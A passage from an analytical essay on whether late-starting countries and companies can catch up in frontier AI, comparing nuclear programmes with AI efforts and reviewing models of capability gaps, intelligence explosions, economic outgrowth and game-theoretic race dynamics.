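- DeepSeek V3: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

DeepSeek used slightly less compute for V3 than Abu Dhabi used for Falcon and got a far better model. V3 has about 670 billion parameters but activates only 37 billion at a time, which let DeepSeek train it on four times as much data as Falcon. DeepSeek also had 15 more months of other people's research to learn from. Still, the comparison suggests that Falcon's main problem was not a shortage of chips.

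Researchers in Abu Dhabi took a different approach with K2 Think, a later Emirati model released in September 2025. They built it by giving extra training to one of Alibaba's Qwen models. K2 Think did well in mathematics for its small size, but this approach depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish good models.

### What the faster followers had

| Effort | Start | Main inputs | What it could copy | Result |
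|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1939 | A small research project | Published physics | No bomb |
| Soviet Union | August 1945 (crash programme) | Over 600,000 people by 1951 | A stolen bomb design | Bomb in 4 years |
| Britain | January 1947 | Limited money, staff from Los Alamos | Its scientists' own experience | Bomb in almost 6 years |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | Up to 60,000 chips, shared with its parent | Published designs, the example of o1 | Near the frontier in about 2 years |
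| xAI | March 2023 | $12 billion in 2024, 200,000 chips | Published designs, staff from rivals | Briefly first in about 2 years |
| Mistral | April 2023 | Under €3 billion by September 2025 | Published designs, staff from rivals | About 8 months behind in May 2025 |
| South Korea | August 2025 | About $390 million | Published designs, but not others' weights | Well behind in July 2026 |
| UAE (Falcon) | By 2023 | Thousands of rented chips | Published designs | Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 |

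Every follower in the table could copy something from a leader, but those that reached or approached the frontier also had large amounts of the scarce input, whether uranium or chips, and people who could use it well. Falcon was a weak model despite a fair amount of compute. Mistral had the skilled people but far fewer chips than xAI.

Capital is the easiest condition for a rich outsider to meet. A large European country or a Gulf state could afford the $12 billion that xAI raised in 2024, although competing has become much more expensive since. In Europe, private investors are unlikely to provide the money. *AI power play*, by Batista Cabanas and Heinz, puts annual venture investment in AI at $60–70 billion in the United States and $7–8 billion in the EU, which is less than xAI alone raised in 2024. Only about 18% of European venture capital crosses a border, which makes it hard to concentrate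 money in one company.

Chips are harder to obtain, because a government that can pay for them still needs an American export licence and must wait for Nvidia to fill its order. South Korea and the United Arab Emirates have both obtained large supply agreements, so this condition is within reach for countries on good terms with the United States. They could still lose access, as Britain did when Congress restricted the sharing of nuclear information in 1946, even though Britain had contributed to the Manhattan Project.

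Skilled staff may be the hardest resource to obtain. Europe trains plenty of researchers. The EU has about 30% more AI professionals per head than the United States, according to Batista Cabanas and Heinz. But three out of four Europeans who do an AI doctorate at an American university stay in the United States for at least five years. Far fewer people have trained a frontier model, and almost all of them work for American or Chinese companies. Mistral's founders show that some will come home or leave an American employer's local office. A state would have to attract dozens more, probably with salaries that a public programme would struggle to justify.

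Late starters also need someone who can make the project a priority and keep it one. Stalin did this through terror and Musk by controlling his own company. Germany's competing research groups had no such leader after the army withdrew, and a programme shared by 27 EU governments might not have one either. South Korea's contest between several teams tests different approaches but divides a small budget.

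### How far the comparison goes

Eight cases are too few to establish which of these conditions is necessary, especially since they tend to occur together. The selection also favours well-known companies such as DeepSeek and xAI, which are famous because they did so well. Many companies that started around the same time did not. The German company Aleph Alpha, for example, announced funding of more than $500 million in 2023 and gave up competing in large general-purpose models the following year. A new government programme would therefore probably face worse odds than the table suggests.

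Estimates of catch-up time also depend on the start date chosen. DeepSeek took about two years to catch up if it began in 2023, but around four if it began when High-Flyer built its cluster. The Soviet Union took four years from Hiroshima or seven from Stalin's first order. Gordin describes a similar problem with forecasts of the Soviet bomb. Experts who agreed on "five years" could mean five years to a first test or to a usable stockpile, and some repeated the figure years later without subtracting the time that had passed. A claim that a country could catch up in AI within five years is equally uncertain unless it states the starting point and the level to be reached.

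Most of the AI cases also date from when entry was cheaper. xAI reached the top in 2025 using clusters with 200,000 chips, and its newer Colossus 2 is several times larger. The leaders' new defences against distillation should also leave followers with less to copy.

Finally, a state building an atomic bomb doesn't need to match the latest design. The Soviet Union copied the 1945 American design four years later, and its bomb could still destroy a city. A late starter that matched the best AI of 2026 in 2030 would still be behind the frontier. If the leader had built superintelligence by then, the value of the older system would depend on what the leader did with its advantage.

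## Models of how a gap grows or closes

The value of an older system would also depend on how far behind it was. Several recent models estimate whether the gap between two AI developers grows or closes once AI does much of the research. Few of the numbers in these models are measured, but the models show what has to be true for a lead to last.

### The follower's own research and what it copies

*Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan, presents a simple model in which a follower makes progress through its own research, at speed *a*, and through diffusion, which closes a share *d* of the capability gap *G* each year. The follower's total speed is *a* + *dG*.

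Suppose the leader halts when the gap is *G*₀. The gap then shrinks at the follower's speed, and after *t* years it is

*G*(*t*) = (*G*₀ + *a*/*d*) × exp(−*dt*) − *a*/*d*

The follower has caught up when this reaches zero. Let *u* = *dG*₀/*a*, the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment of the halt. Setting the gap to zero gives

catch-up time = ln(1 + *u*)/*d*

Now for the lag. If the follower was keeping pace before the halt, the leader was also moving at speed *a* + *dG*₀, so it needed this long to cover the gap:

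lag = *G*₀/(*a* + *dG*₀) = *u*/(*d*(1 + *u*))

Dividing the first result by the second removes *d*:

catch-up time/lag = (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*)/*u*

As *u* approaches zero, the ratio approaches 1, so a follower that does all its own research catches up in a time equal to its lag. The more a follower relies on diffusion, the higher the ratio, because there is less to copy as the gap closes and the follower must do the remaining research itself.

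Gan takes the inputs from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), which estimates that the United States leads China by 4–8 months but that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. A six-month lag and a twelve-month catch-up time give a ratio of 2, which requires *u* to be about 3.9, since (4.9 × ln 4.9)/3.9 ≈ 2.

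| Lag | Catch-up time/lag | *u* | Share of follower's progress from diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3 | 15.8 | 94% |
| 6 months | 2 | 3.9 | 80% |
| 8 months | 1.5 | 1.4 | 58% |

In the middle case, China's own research moves at about a fifth of American speed. This estimate depends heavily on the judgement that China would need twelve months to make up a six-month lag. If it needed eight months, diffusion would supply about 45% of its progress instead of 80%.

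Followers with the same lag can therefore differ greatly in strength. Gan also has a fuller model, in which compute grows and better AI speeds up research. There, if the leader halted, a follower six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months with equal compute and no copying, but in 12 months if it depended mostly on diffusion. For the dependent follower, halving the diffusion rate would lengthen the catch-up time to 14.9 months, and cutting its own research speed by a quarter would lengthen it to 13.5 months.

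### When the leader speeds up

The argument about superintelligence concerns a leader that accelerates. If the leader moves at a steady speed *F*, the gap changes at a rate of *F* − *a* − *dG*, so it settles at

*G* = (*F* − *a*)/*d*

Gan derives this formula to study leaders that slow down. The following example extends the paper by applying the formula to a leader that speeds up.

Let one unit of capability be what the leader gains in a year at its original speed, so *F* = 1. If *a* = 0.5 and *d* = 1 per year, the gap settles at half a unit, which is a lag of six months. Now suppose AI takes over much of the leader's research and raises *F* to 4, while *a* and *d* stay the same. The gap then settles at 3.5 units, seven times as large as before, but the lag at the leader's new speed rises only to 10.5 months.

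This supports the third premise, because a follower that still looks less than a year behind could face a rival with vastly better AI. However fast the leader goes, the lag in this model can never exceed 1/*d*, here twelve months, because a faster leader also leaves more to copy, but the capability gap has no upper limit. This does not settle whether a large gap would bring dominance.

The lag can even fall just after the leader speeds up, because the follower is still repeating progress that the leader made at its earlier, slower pace, and has more to copy than before. In the example, the lag drops from six months to about four over the first four months, while the gap nearly triples. The lag returns to six months after about eight months and then keeps rising. A government that watched only the lag could think it was catching up when the leader was starting to pull away.

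The result changes if the follower's research or the diffusion rate speeds up too:

| What changes | *F* | *a* | *d* | Gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 6 months |
| Only the leader speeds up | 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 10.5 months |
| Follower's research speeds up as much | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 months |
| Diffusion speeds up as much | 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.9 | 2.6 months |
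| Both speed up as much | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 1.5 months |
| Leader speeds up, diffusion falls by three quarters | 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 14 | 3.5 years |

If everything speeds up fourfold, the gap stays the same and the lag shrinks to six weeks. If the leader speeds up and also stops most of the copying, it pulls far ahead. An outsider that does almost no research of its own lags by about 1/*d*, however fast the leader moves, so its position depends almost entirely on how quickly it can absorb others' work.

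Gan's fuller model lets the follower's research speed up as its own AI models improve. When both countries race at full speed, the time the follower would need to catch up if the leader stopped falls from 12 months to a low of 9.9. But towards the end, the same lead in months means a larger gap in capability, because the leader is progressing faster. The leader takes 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that beats top experts at everything, and it covers the second half of that distance in the last three months. By Gan's equations, a rival exactly six months behind when the leader finishes would have covered only about 30% of the distance.

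### How much AI speeds up AI research

There is good evidence that AI does a growing share of AI research and development. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report figures from Anthropic. AI wrote a few per cent of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% by May 2026. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

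A company five months behind Anthropic on this measure would have been at 1% when Anthropic reached 26%. Even a follower with a short lag can therefore miss most of an acceleration for a while. But followers can also use the leader's models. A Chinese programmer who uses Claude through a reseller has nearly the same coding help as an American one, so selling the best models speeds up both the follower's research and diffusion.

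More AI labour does not guarantee faster progress, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Economists compare the two effects with a number called the returns to research effort. Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates if this number is above 1 and slows if it is below. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three subfields of AI. If returns stayed that high and nothing else slowed research, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. The estimates rest on limited data from a period when people did the research.

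Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, treats the same problem like the spread of a disease. The model's "reproduction number" compares how much an improvement in AI helps later research with how quickly that research is getting harder. Above 1, improvements amplify each other from one development cycle to the next. Burtsev varies only the strength of this feedback and gets very different intervals between AGI and superintelligence:

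| Feedback | Time from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|
| None | 72 years |
| Weak, never self-amplifying | 53 years |
| Briefly self-amplifying | 12 years |
| Strong | 2.7 years |
| Very strong | 5 months |

These are illustrations rather than forecasts, but they show why China's lag could matter little or be disastrous. A country six months behind on the same path would lose little if the interval between AGI and superintelligence was twelve years, but if it was five months, the country would not yet have AGI when its rival had superintelligence.

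In Burtsev's model the self-amplifying period also ends, because research gets harder as AI approaches the limits of current methods. If the leader in the earlier example then slowed from *F* = 4 back to *F* = 1, the gap would shrink from 3.5 units to 1.6 within a year and eventually return to 0.5. The leader's advantage would then be temporary, and the third premise would depend on what the leader did while it lasted. But a new method could move the limits and start another self-amplifying period, and Burtsev does not try to predict how often that would happen.

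### Limits from time and compute

The time needed to make each new generation of AI limits how fast the feedback can go. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that many models let capability rise to infinity by a fixed date, which can only happen if this time shrinks towards zero. A large training run can currently take three months or more. Developers can shorten the cycle by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but the cycle probably has some minimum length.

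The length of a generation also affects how much a lag matters. A lead of a few months matters far more when capability doubles quickly, as in Bostrom's comparison of two projects six months apart. A minimum generation time limits how many generations fit into those months, but Ord still expects self-improvement to widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, and make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

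Compute could be a tighter limit, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. A million AI researchers with too few chips would spend most of their time waiting. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate how easily research labour can replace compute, and get opposite answers from two versions of their model. In the first, labour is a good substitute, so AI researchers could speed up progress without many more chips. The second assumes that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models. In that version, labour can replace almost no compute, and progress can accelerate only as fast as compute grows.

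Nobody knows which version is right. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in very large models, but Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small experiments and may get better at it.

Human work could be another bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates improvements that let the same chips do more research from improvements that reduce the share of tasks only people can do. Both matter because research tasks depend on each other, so extra AI labour on some cannot fully make up for slow human work on the rest. The paper leaves out compute for experiments, so an intelligence explosion may be harder to reach than its conditions suggest.

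A compute bottleneck would slow the leader, but it would not necessarily help a late starter. If experiments limit progress, research goes fastest where there are the most chips. Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of progress, so a country with ten times as much compute as its rival moves about three times as fast at the same level of capability. China would face a slower leader, but clever human or AI researchers could do even less to make up for its shortage of chips.

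### How *AI 2027* makes a compute lead last

*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario of a fast takeoff, shows China trailing the United States by three to six months through 2028. China steals American algorithms and finished models but never fully closes the gap. Many readers thought the scenario underestimated China, and the AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* responds with an argument about compute.

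The scenario starts from an estimate that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024, China 15% and everyone else 10%. Despite this fivefold advantage, the American lead in the scenario is only a few months. American chips belong to many competing companies, while China is assumed to gather most of its own into one national project. That project has 10% of the world's compute and the leading American project has 15–20%, or 1.5 to 2 times as much.

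The AI Futures Project expects the rest of the American advantage to come from keeping this ratio. Neither side can get far ahead through better algorithms alone, because algorithms leak. China can't get chips that way, and it cannot make enough of its own before the early 2030s. Once AI does the research, the amount of research labour is roughly the available compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so a country with twice the compute can run twice as many AI researchers of the same quality. Their discoveries make its software more efficient, which further increases its AI labour.

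Critics pointed out that China has four times as many people as the United States and twice as many new doctorates in science and engineering. *Why America Wins* replies that talent matters less than it seems. In the AI Futures Project's model, a research workforce 1,000 times as large and made up entirely of people as good as the best human researchers speeds up progress only 25-fold, because compute runs short. The paper concludes that a Chinese talent advantage of two to four times would make hardly any difference.

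That conclusion seems too strong. If speed rises as a constant power of talent, a 25-fold gain from 1,000 times the talent implies about a 1.4-fold gain from twice the talent and a 1.9-fold gain from four times. If China had an advantage of that size, it could roughly cancel the American compute lead in the scenario. The better reply is that human talent stops mattering much to either side once AI researchers vastly outnumber people.

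This would also affect outsiders. An outsider that could run good AI researchers on its own chips would have much less need to hire people who have trained frontier models, but it would still need the chips and somebody willing to supply the models.

China has not so far concentrated its chips as the scenario expected, so the leading American companies have a larger compute advantage over any single Chinese project than *Why America Wins* assumed. China's lag in August was about seven months, slightly longer than the scenario's three to six. The longer lag fits the argument about compute, but it doesn't test the argument about AI researchers, which had barely begun to matter.

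The argument also depends on the intelligence explosion happening early. The AI Futures Project agrees that China will be in a strong position if it does not happen until the 2030s. The project thinks strict enforcement of export controls could preserve a strong American lead until 2035 and beyond, while lax enforcement would leave a slight lead in 2027 that shrinks to almost nothing by 2030.

### Do innovations still spread?

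Robin Hanson's 2014 reply to Bostrom continued a dispute from 2008, when he debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to redesign itself might improve so quickly that one small project could overtake the rest of the world. Hanson replied that innovations spread, so developers who share and trade them should outpace those who work alone. He argued that a project could pull far ahead only if unusually few of its innovations leaked out.

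Yudkowsky doubted that AIs built in different ways could share much of what they had learned. Hanson has turned out to be closer to the truth on that point, since distillation now transfers skills between models from rival companies.

But diffusion has depended on people who change jobs, publish papers and talk to each other, and on companies that sell their best models. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that leaks and spying will fall sharply once AI does the research, because no human would then need to know the important secrets, and a company can keep its AIs from talking more easily than it can keep people across a whole industry from talking. The commenter thinks even a small nation could outgrow everyone else if it were years, or perhaps months, ahead and the others neither attacked it nor imposed a very strict embargo.

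The last case in the table above, where a lower diffusion rate turns a lag of months into one of years, assumes that the developer can control its AIs and keep out hackers. The AI Futures Project says that American companies are still far from being secure against foreign governments, so China might steal superhuman AI soon after they build it. A model of steady diffusion leaves out the theft of a single AI system, which could close most of the gap in a day.

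Secrecy can also slow the leader down. Burtsev shows that several developers can be self-amplifying together even when none of them is alone. For example, if each of two developers' improvements reproduce at a rate of 0.7 within its own company and 0.4 in the other, progress would die out at either company alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. In Burtsev's illustrative scenarios, developers who share freely get from AGI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, while closed laboratories take 6.1 years, even though they put in more effort and have a shorter development cycle. A secretive leader might therefore be easier to catch, unless it is so far ahead that it has nothing to learn from others.

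Innovations can also spread too slowly to help, as they did for many countries after the Industrial Revolution. According to *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth*, Mali's income per head was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today. Hanson's argument is therefore more reassuring for China than for countries without chips, power or skilled engineers.

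### Outgrowing everyone else

A lead in AI could also last because it makes the leader's economy grow faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI will probably compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while AI's total cognitive work has been growing more than 500 times as fast. Total research effort should surge once the two are similar in size. Progress would speed up most in fields such as mathematics and computer science, and less where experiments are slow or expensive.

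Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, considers what this could do to the balance between countries. If two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, the larger one stays larger by the same factor. But if AI and robots let an economy turn its output into more workers, growth itself may keep accelerating. Davidson illustrates this with the formula

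*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is the starting size of the economy and *k* is a constant. The larger economy now grows faster because it is larger. If one country starts out twice as large as another, it will be six times as large by the time its own output has grown fivefold.

Trade weakens this result because countries that trade freely grow as one bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the other countries could outgrow it by trading freely among themselves. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. He thinks AI could plausibly raise the American share to about 70%, if that share grew as much as Britain's did during the Industrial Revolution. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half, so a late-starting state's prospects may depend on which bloc it belongs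 to.

Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection. Since most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, German workers, for example, might use instructions from American AI to build advanced robots in German factories, and those robots would then build more robots in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to stop American companies from making very profitable sales. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. He also notes that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth much.

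*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast an automated economy could grow without any new technology. It uses 2017 American data on what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and assumes robots and AI replace all workers. Output then doubles about once a year, or in well under two years including construction delays. Binder points out that a two-year head start would mean four times the production.

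On the same assumptions, a seven-month head start would give the leader only about 1.5 times the follower's production, and the ratio would not grow as long as both economies doubled at the same rate. A follower with a larger industrial base could make up the difference. In the podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI but still win industrial dominance. China is the obvious candidate because it is already the world's largest manufacturer.

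The industrial build-up would also start slowly. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double the first time. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that robot production now doubles about every three years on average and cannot grow much faster until new factories open. A shortage of precision gears limits humanoid robot production to about 500,000 a year, about 30 times current output. A follower that got AGI a few months after the leader would therefore miss very little of the build-up, unless the leader used superintelligence to find much faster ways of building.

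### Which numbers are measured

| Quantity | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| China's lag | 4–8 months | Judgement, broadly in line with measured test scores |
| China's catch-up time if the leader halts | About 12 months | Judgement |
| Share of China's progress from diffusion | About 80% | Calculated from the lag and catch-up time |
| Leader's speed-up in the worked example | Fourfold | Assumed |
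| Time from automated coding to AI that beats top experts | 18 months | Judgement |
| Returns to research effort | 1.2–1.9 | Estimated from past progress in three subfields |
| How well AI labour replaces compute | Very well or hardly at all | Estimated from limited data, depending on the model |
| Speed-up from 1,000 times the research talent | 25-fold | Calculated in a model |
| Strength of feedback in Burtsev's scenarios | Varies | Assumed |
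| Doubling time of an automated economy | About a year | Calculated from 2017 data, assuming full automation |

The diffusion rate has the greatest influence on whether a lead lasts, and nobody has measured it directly. A good test would be a leader halting development for a few months. Without such a test, better data from the companies would still narrow the estimates of acceleration. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making AI companies report how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and AI labour. Researchers need this information to estimate the returns to research effort.

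## Game theory and war games: how the expected date changes incentives

Most of those models take each country's speed as given, but game theory treats it as a choice. Game theorists look for equilibria, which are combinations of choices where no player would gain by changing only its own. An equilibrium can still be bad for everyone, which is why two states might race towards something that both fear.

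### The first race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced a model that many later ones build on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also its probability of avoiding disaster, so a winner with a level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

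A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams both know who is ahead, and the leader's capability is 0.2 higher. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − 0.2, which gives it an expected payoff of about *s* − 0.2. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). Competing isn't worthwhile if *s* is 0.2/*e* or lower, so the leader chooses *s* = 0.2/*e*. With *e* = 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80%. With *e* = 0.5, the safety level is 0.4 and the risk is 60%.

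A leader whose advantage is at least *e* can choose complete safety, because no follower would find it worthwhile to compete. In this model, a close follower therefore makes the leader reckless, while an outsider far behind has no effect.

A disaster is usually more likely when there are more teams or when teams have more information about capabilities. If capabilities vary randomly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the risk of disaster with two teams is 50% when neither knows any team's capability and 67% when both know every team's. With five teams, the risks are 80% and 83%.

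The model contains no dates, so a short timeline matters only if it changes one of the model's variables. For example, it could raise enmity by convincing governments that the winner will dominate everyone else.

### Pausing or racing at a 15% risk

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, apply similar reasoning to two states that each decide whether to pause or race towards superintelligence. Four quantities determine what they do:

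- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's advantage in compute, research and wealth. It is 0 if the two are level.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of lost control, *C*, is how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good a safe victory would be. At *C* = 2 it is twice as bad.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, measures how unsure everyone is about what it takes to build superintelligence, or whether anyone can.

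A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat 1 − *W* and a catastrophe −*C*. If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

*P* = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ))

Racing against a state that pauses adds 0.15 to the racer's side of the gap. But a racer that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, which would be a catastrophe for both states. That 15% chance is a guess informed by surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

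"Pausing" here effectively means developing AI very carefully instead of quickly. A state that pauses can still win, and if it does, its superintelligence is certain to be safe.

Four situations, which the paper calls worlds, can result:

- In **Safe Harmony**, both states pause, and neither has a reason to do anything else.
- In **Preemption**, both race, because each fears its rival's victory more than a catastrophe.
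- In **Trust**, both would rather pause together than race together, but each will race if it expects the other to. Either outcome is stable.
- In **Subversion**, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

The paper's formulas show how the harm from losing control determines which world results. The table assumes that the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and that uncertainty is low (σ = 0.1).

| Capability gap | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
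|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | *C* below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 0.2 | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |
| 0.5 | Never | Never | Below 4.1 | Above 4.1 |

Two evenly matched states both race unless they think a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as victory would be good. Even then, they need to trust each other to pause, unless they think a catastrophe would be far worse than that. A smaller prize makes pausing easier. If the value of winning, *W*, falls to 0.7, evenly matched states can sustain a mutual pause once the harm from a catastrophe, *C*, reaches 0.8.

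More uncertainty has a similar effect, because neither side can be sure that a sprint would pay off. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the 1.6 in the table to about 0.8 and the 8.9 to about 2.2. A nearer date could therefore encourage racing if states learn what superintelligence requires as it approaches, because their uncertainty would fall and they would need a greater fear of catastrophe to hold back.

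### When the leader pauses and the laggard races

Subversion is the most interesting case for a late starter. In the table below, the gap is 0.2 and a catastrophe is twice as bad as victory is good. Each cell gives the leader's expected payoff first and the laggard's second.

| | Laggard pauses | Laggard races |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.51, 0.21 |
| Leader races | 0.53, −0.26 | 0.45, −0.20 |

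The laggard does better by racing, whatever the leader does. If the leader pauses, racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The leader could restore its own 88% chance by racing too, but the risk of catastrophe would then be 15% whoever won. If the leader pauses, the risk is only about 6%, because a catastrophe happens only if the laggard wins and then loses control. So the leader pauses, accepting a much smaller chance of winning in exchange for a lower risk of catastrophe.

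A state that is behind can have a reason to take more risk, because it has less to protect if it expects to lose anyway. It can also benefit from the leader's caution, since a leader with a lot to lose prefers safety.

The model exaggerates this for outsiders because it treats racing as free. At a gap of 0.5, racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 0.7% to 2.9%, and in the model the laggard races unless a catastrophe would be more than four times as bad as victory would be good. No finance ministry would fund a frontier programme at those odds. Subversion is therefore more plausible for China than for South Korea or France. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reviews older economic models of patent races, which found that firms far behind can become discouraged.

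Roussel and colleagues think governments are becoming more afraid of losing control, which would make a mutual pause more likely. They cite opinion polls, the international declaration signed at Bletchley Park in 2023 and the safety institutes that governments founded afterwards. But a government can found a safety institute and still value victory more than safety, so this evidence is of little use for estimating *C*.

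The model also covers a single decision by two states, and the race ends when one of them wins. In reality, the loser might continue and build its own superintelligence. According to the paper, adding more states would probably make a pause harder to sustain.

### What a nearer date changes

Neither model can show what happens as the date approaches. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), includes time directly. In its model, two equally strong countries repeatedly choose between normal and accelerated development of AGI. In each round there is a probability *p* that nobody develops it, so a nearer expected date means a lower *p*.

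The first country to develop AGI receives *A* and the other *B*. If either country was accelerating when AGI arrived, both pay a cost *c* for the extra danger. A country that develops at normal speed while its rival accelerates has a chance *x*, below one half, of being first. The net gain from accelerating alone, if AGI arrives in that round, is therefore

*K* = (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*

If *K* is positive, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each accelerates no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. If *K* is negative, they have a coordination problem, and mutual restraint is stable as long as each expects the other to hold back.

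AI also earns money before AGI arrives. Suppose a country earns *R* per round if both develop at normal speed and *F* if it accelerates alone. If both commit to one speed until AGI arrives, restraint is stable when

*K*(1 − *p*)/*p* < *R* − *F*

The report concludes that cooperation is easier when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, but under its formula this holds only if *K* is positive. A nearer date gives more weight to what happens when AGI arrives, which can be a reason either to race or to hold back. The table shows both cases, with rounds of one year and *K* set to 10 or −10.

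| Expected wait for AGI | *p* | If racing pays (*K* = 10), restraint is stable only if it earns | If racing is too dangerous (*K* = −10), restraint is stable unless acceleration earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.5 | Over 10 more a year | At least 10 more a year |
| 5 years | 0.8 | Over 2.5 more a year | At least 2.5 more a year |
| 10 years | 0.9 | Over 1.1 more a year | At least 1.1 more a year |

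As the expected date of superintelligence approaches, two governments that mainly want to win will find restraint harder, while two that mainly fear disaster will find it easier. Governments that fear disaster will struggle more with restraint when the date is distant, because years of commercial profit from moving fast outweigh a danger that is still far off.

A short wait for AGI also makes an agreement on restraint harder to sustain. If countries can observe each other, they can deter violations by threatening to accelerate permanently after any breach. This threat works best when many rounds remain. If AGI is likely within a year, a country that breaks the agreement may win before its rival can respond.

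Abraham and colleagues treat both countries as equally strong, which limits what their model can show about late starters. For an outsider, accelerating would hardly change the chance of being first, so (0.5 − *x*) would shrink towards zero and the danger would outweigh the gain. They also note that a second mover might benefit from the leader's work. If second place were worth more than first, no country would have a reason to hurry.

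A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), adds risks that build up along the way, such as misuse and proliferation, and finds that these could also create conditions for cooperation.

### Why danger may not slow a race

Other models are less hopeful. Under standard investment theory, it is better to wait when a decision is both risky and uncertain, yet the United States and China are investing faster while acknowledging that AGI could be catastrophic. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan argues that they do this because each fears the other will reach AGI first.

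In Tan's model, the expected loss from a catastrophe is the same for the leader and the follower. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) explains that this loss therefore cancels out when a state compares being first with being second. If the loss is large enough, states race even though the project has a negative expected value. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), the economists Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn get a similar result for companies once the market for AGI is large enough.

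These results appear to contradict the finding that a sufficiently bad catastrophe makes states pause. The models differ in whether a state can reduce the danger by holding back. In Roussel and colleagues' model it can, because a careful state might win and its AI would be safe. In Tan's model, a state suffers the same expected loss whether it comes first or second, so it has no reason to let its rival go ahead. Which model is more realistic depends on how much safer a careful winner's AI would be.

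Whether companies keep racing also depends on how quickly each can see that the other has stopped. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies advance the frontier, and each step adds to the risk of a disaster that ends both businesses. If each can immediately see when the other stops, they stop at a definite point. If detection is slow, racing until disaster can be an equilibrium, and it becomes the only equilibrium if each company thinks its rival is too likely never to stop.

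This seems to conflict with Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which information increases the danger. But the teams in that model learn how strong their rivals are and then make one decision, whereas these companies see what their rivals do and can respond. Knowing that a rival is close behind encourages haste, but knowing that it has stopped makes it safer to stop too. A short timeline makes slow detection more dangerous, since a rival can make more progress before anyone notices.

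*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), by the same economists, describes an equilibrium in which a leader's pause helps the follower without increasing the danger. In its model, a disaster becomes possible only when the most capable AI gets ahead of safety research. The follower races to catch up, while the leader advances to a chosen point and waits there until either safety research or the follower reaches the same level. After that, both advance no faster than safety research does.

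Here the follower adds no risk by catching up, because only the frontier is dangerous. In Subversion, a racing laggard is dangerous because it may win with an unsafe system. A Chinese company that copied a model Americans had already made safe would be closer to the first case, while one that took shortcuts to overtake a paused leader would be closer to the second.

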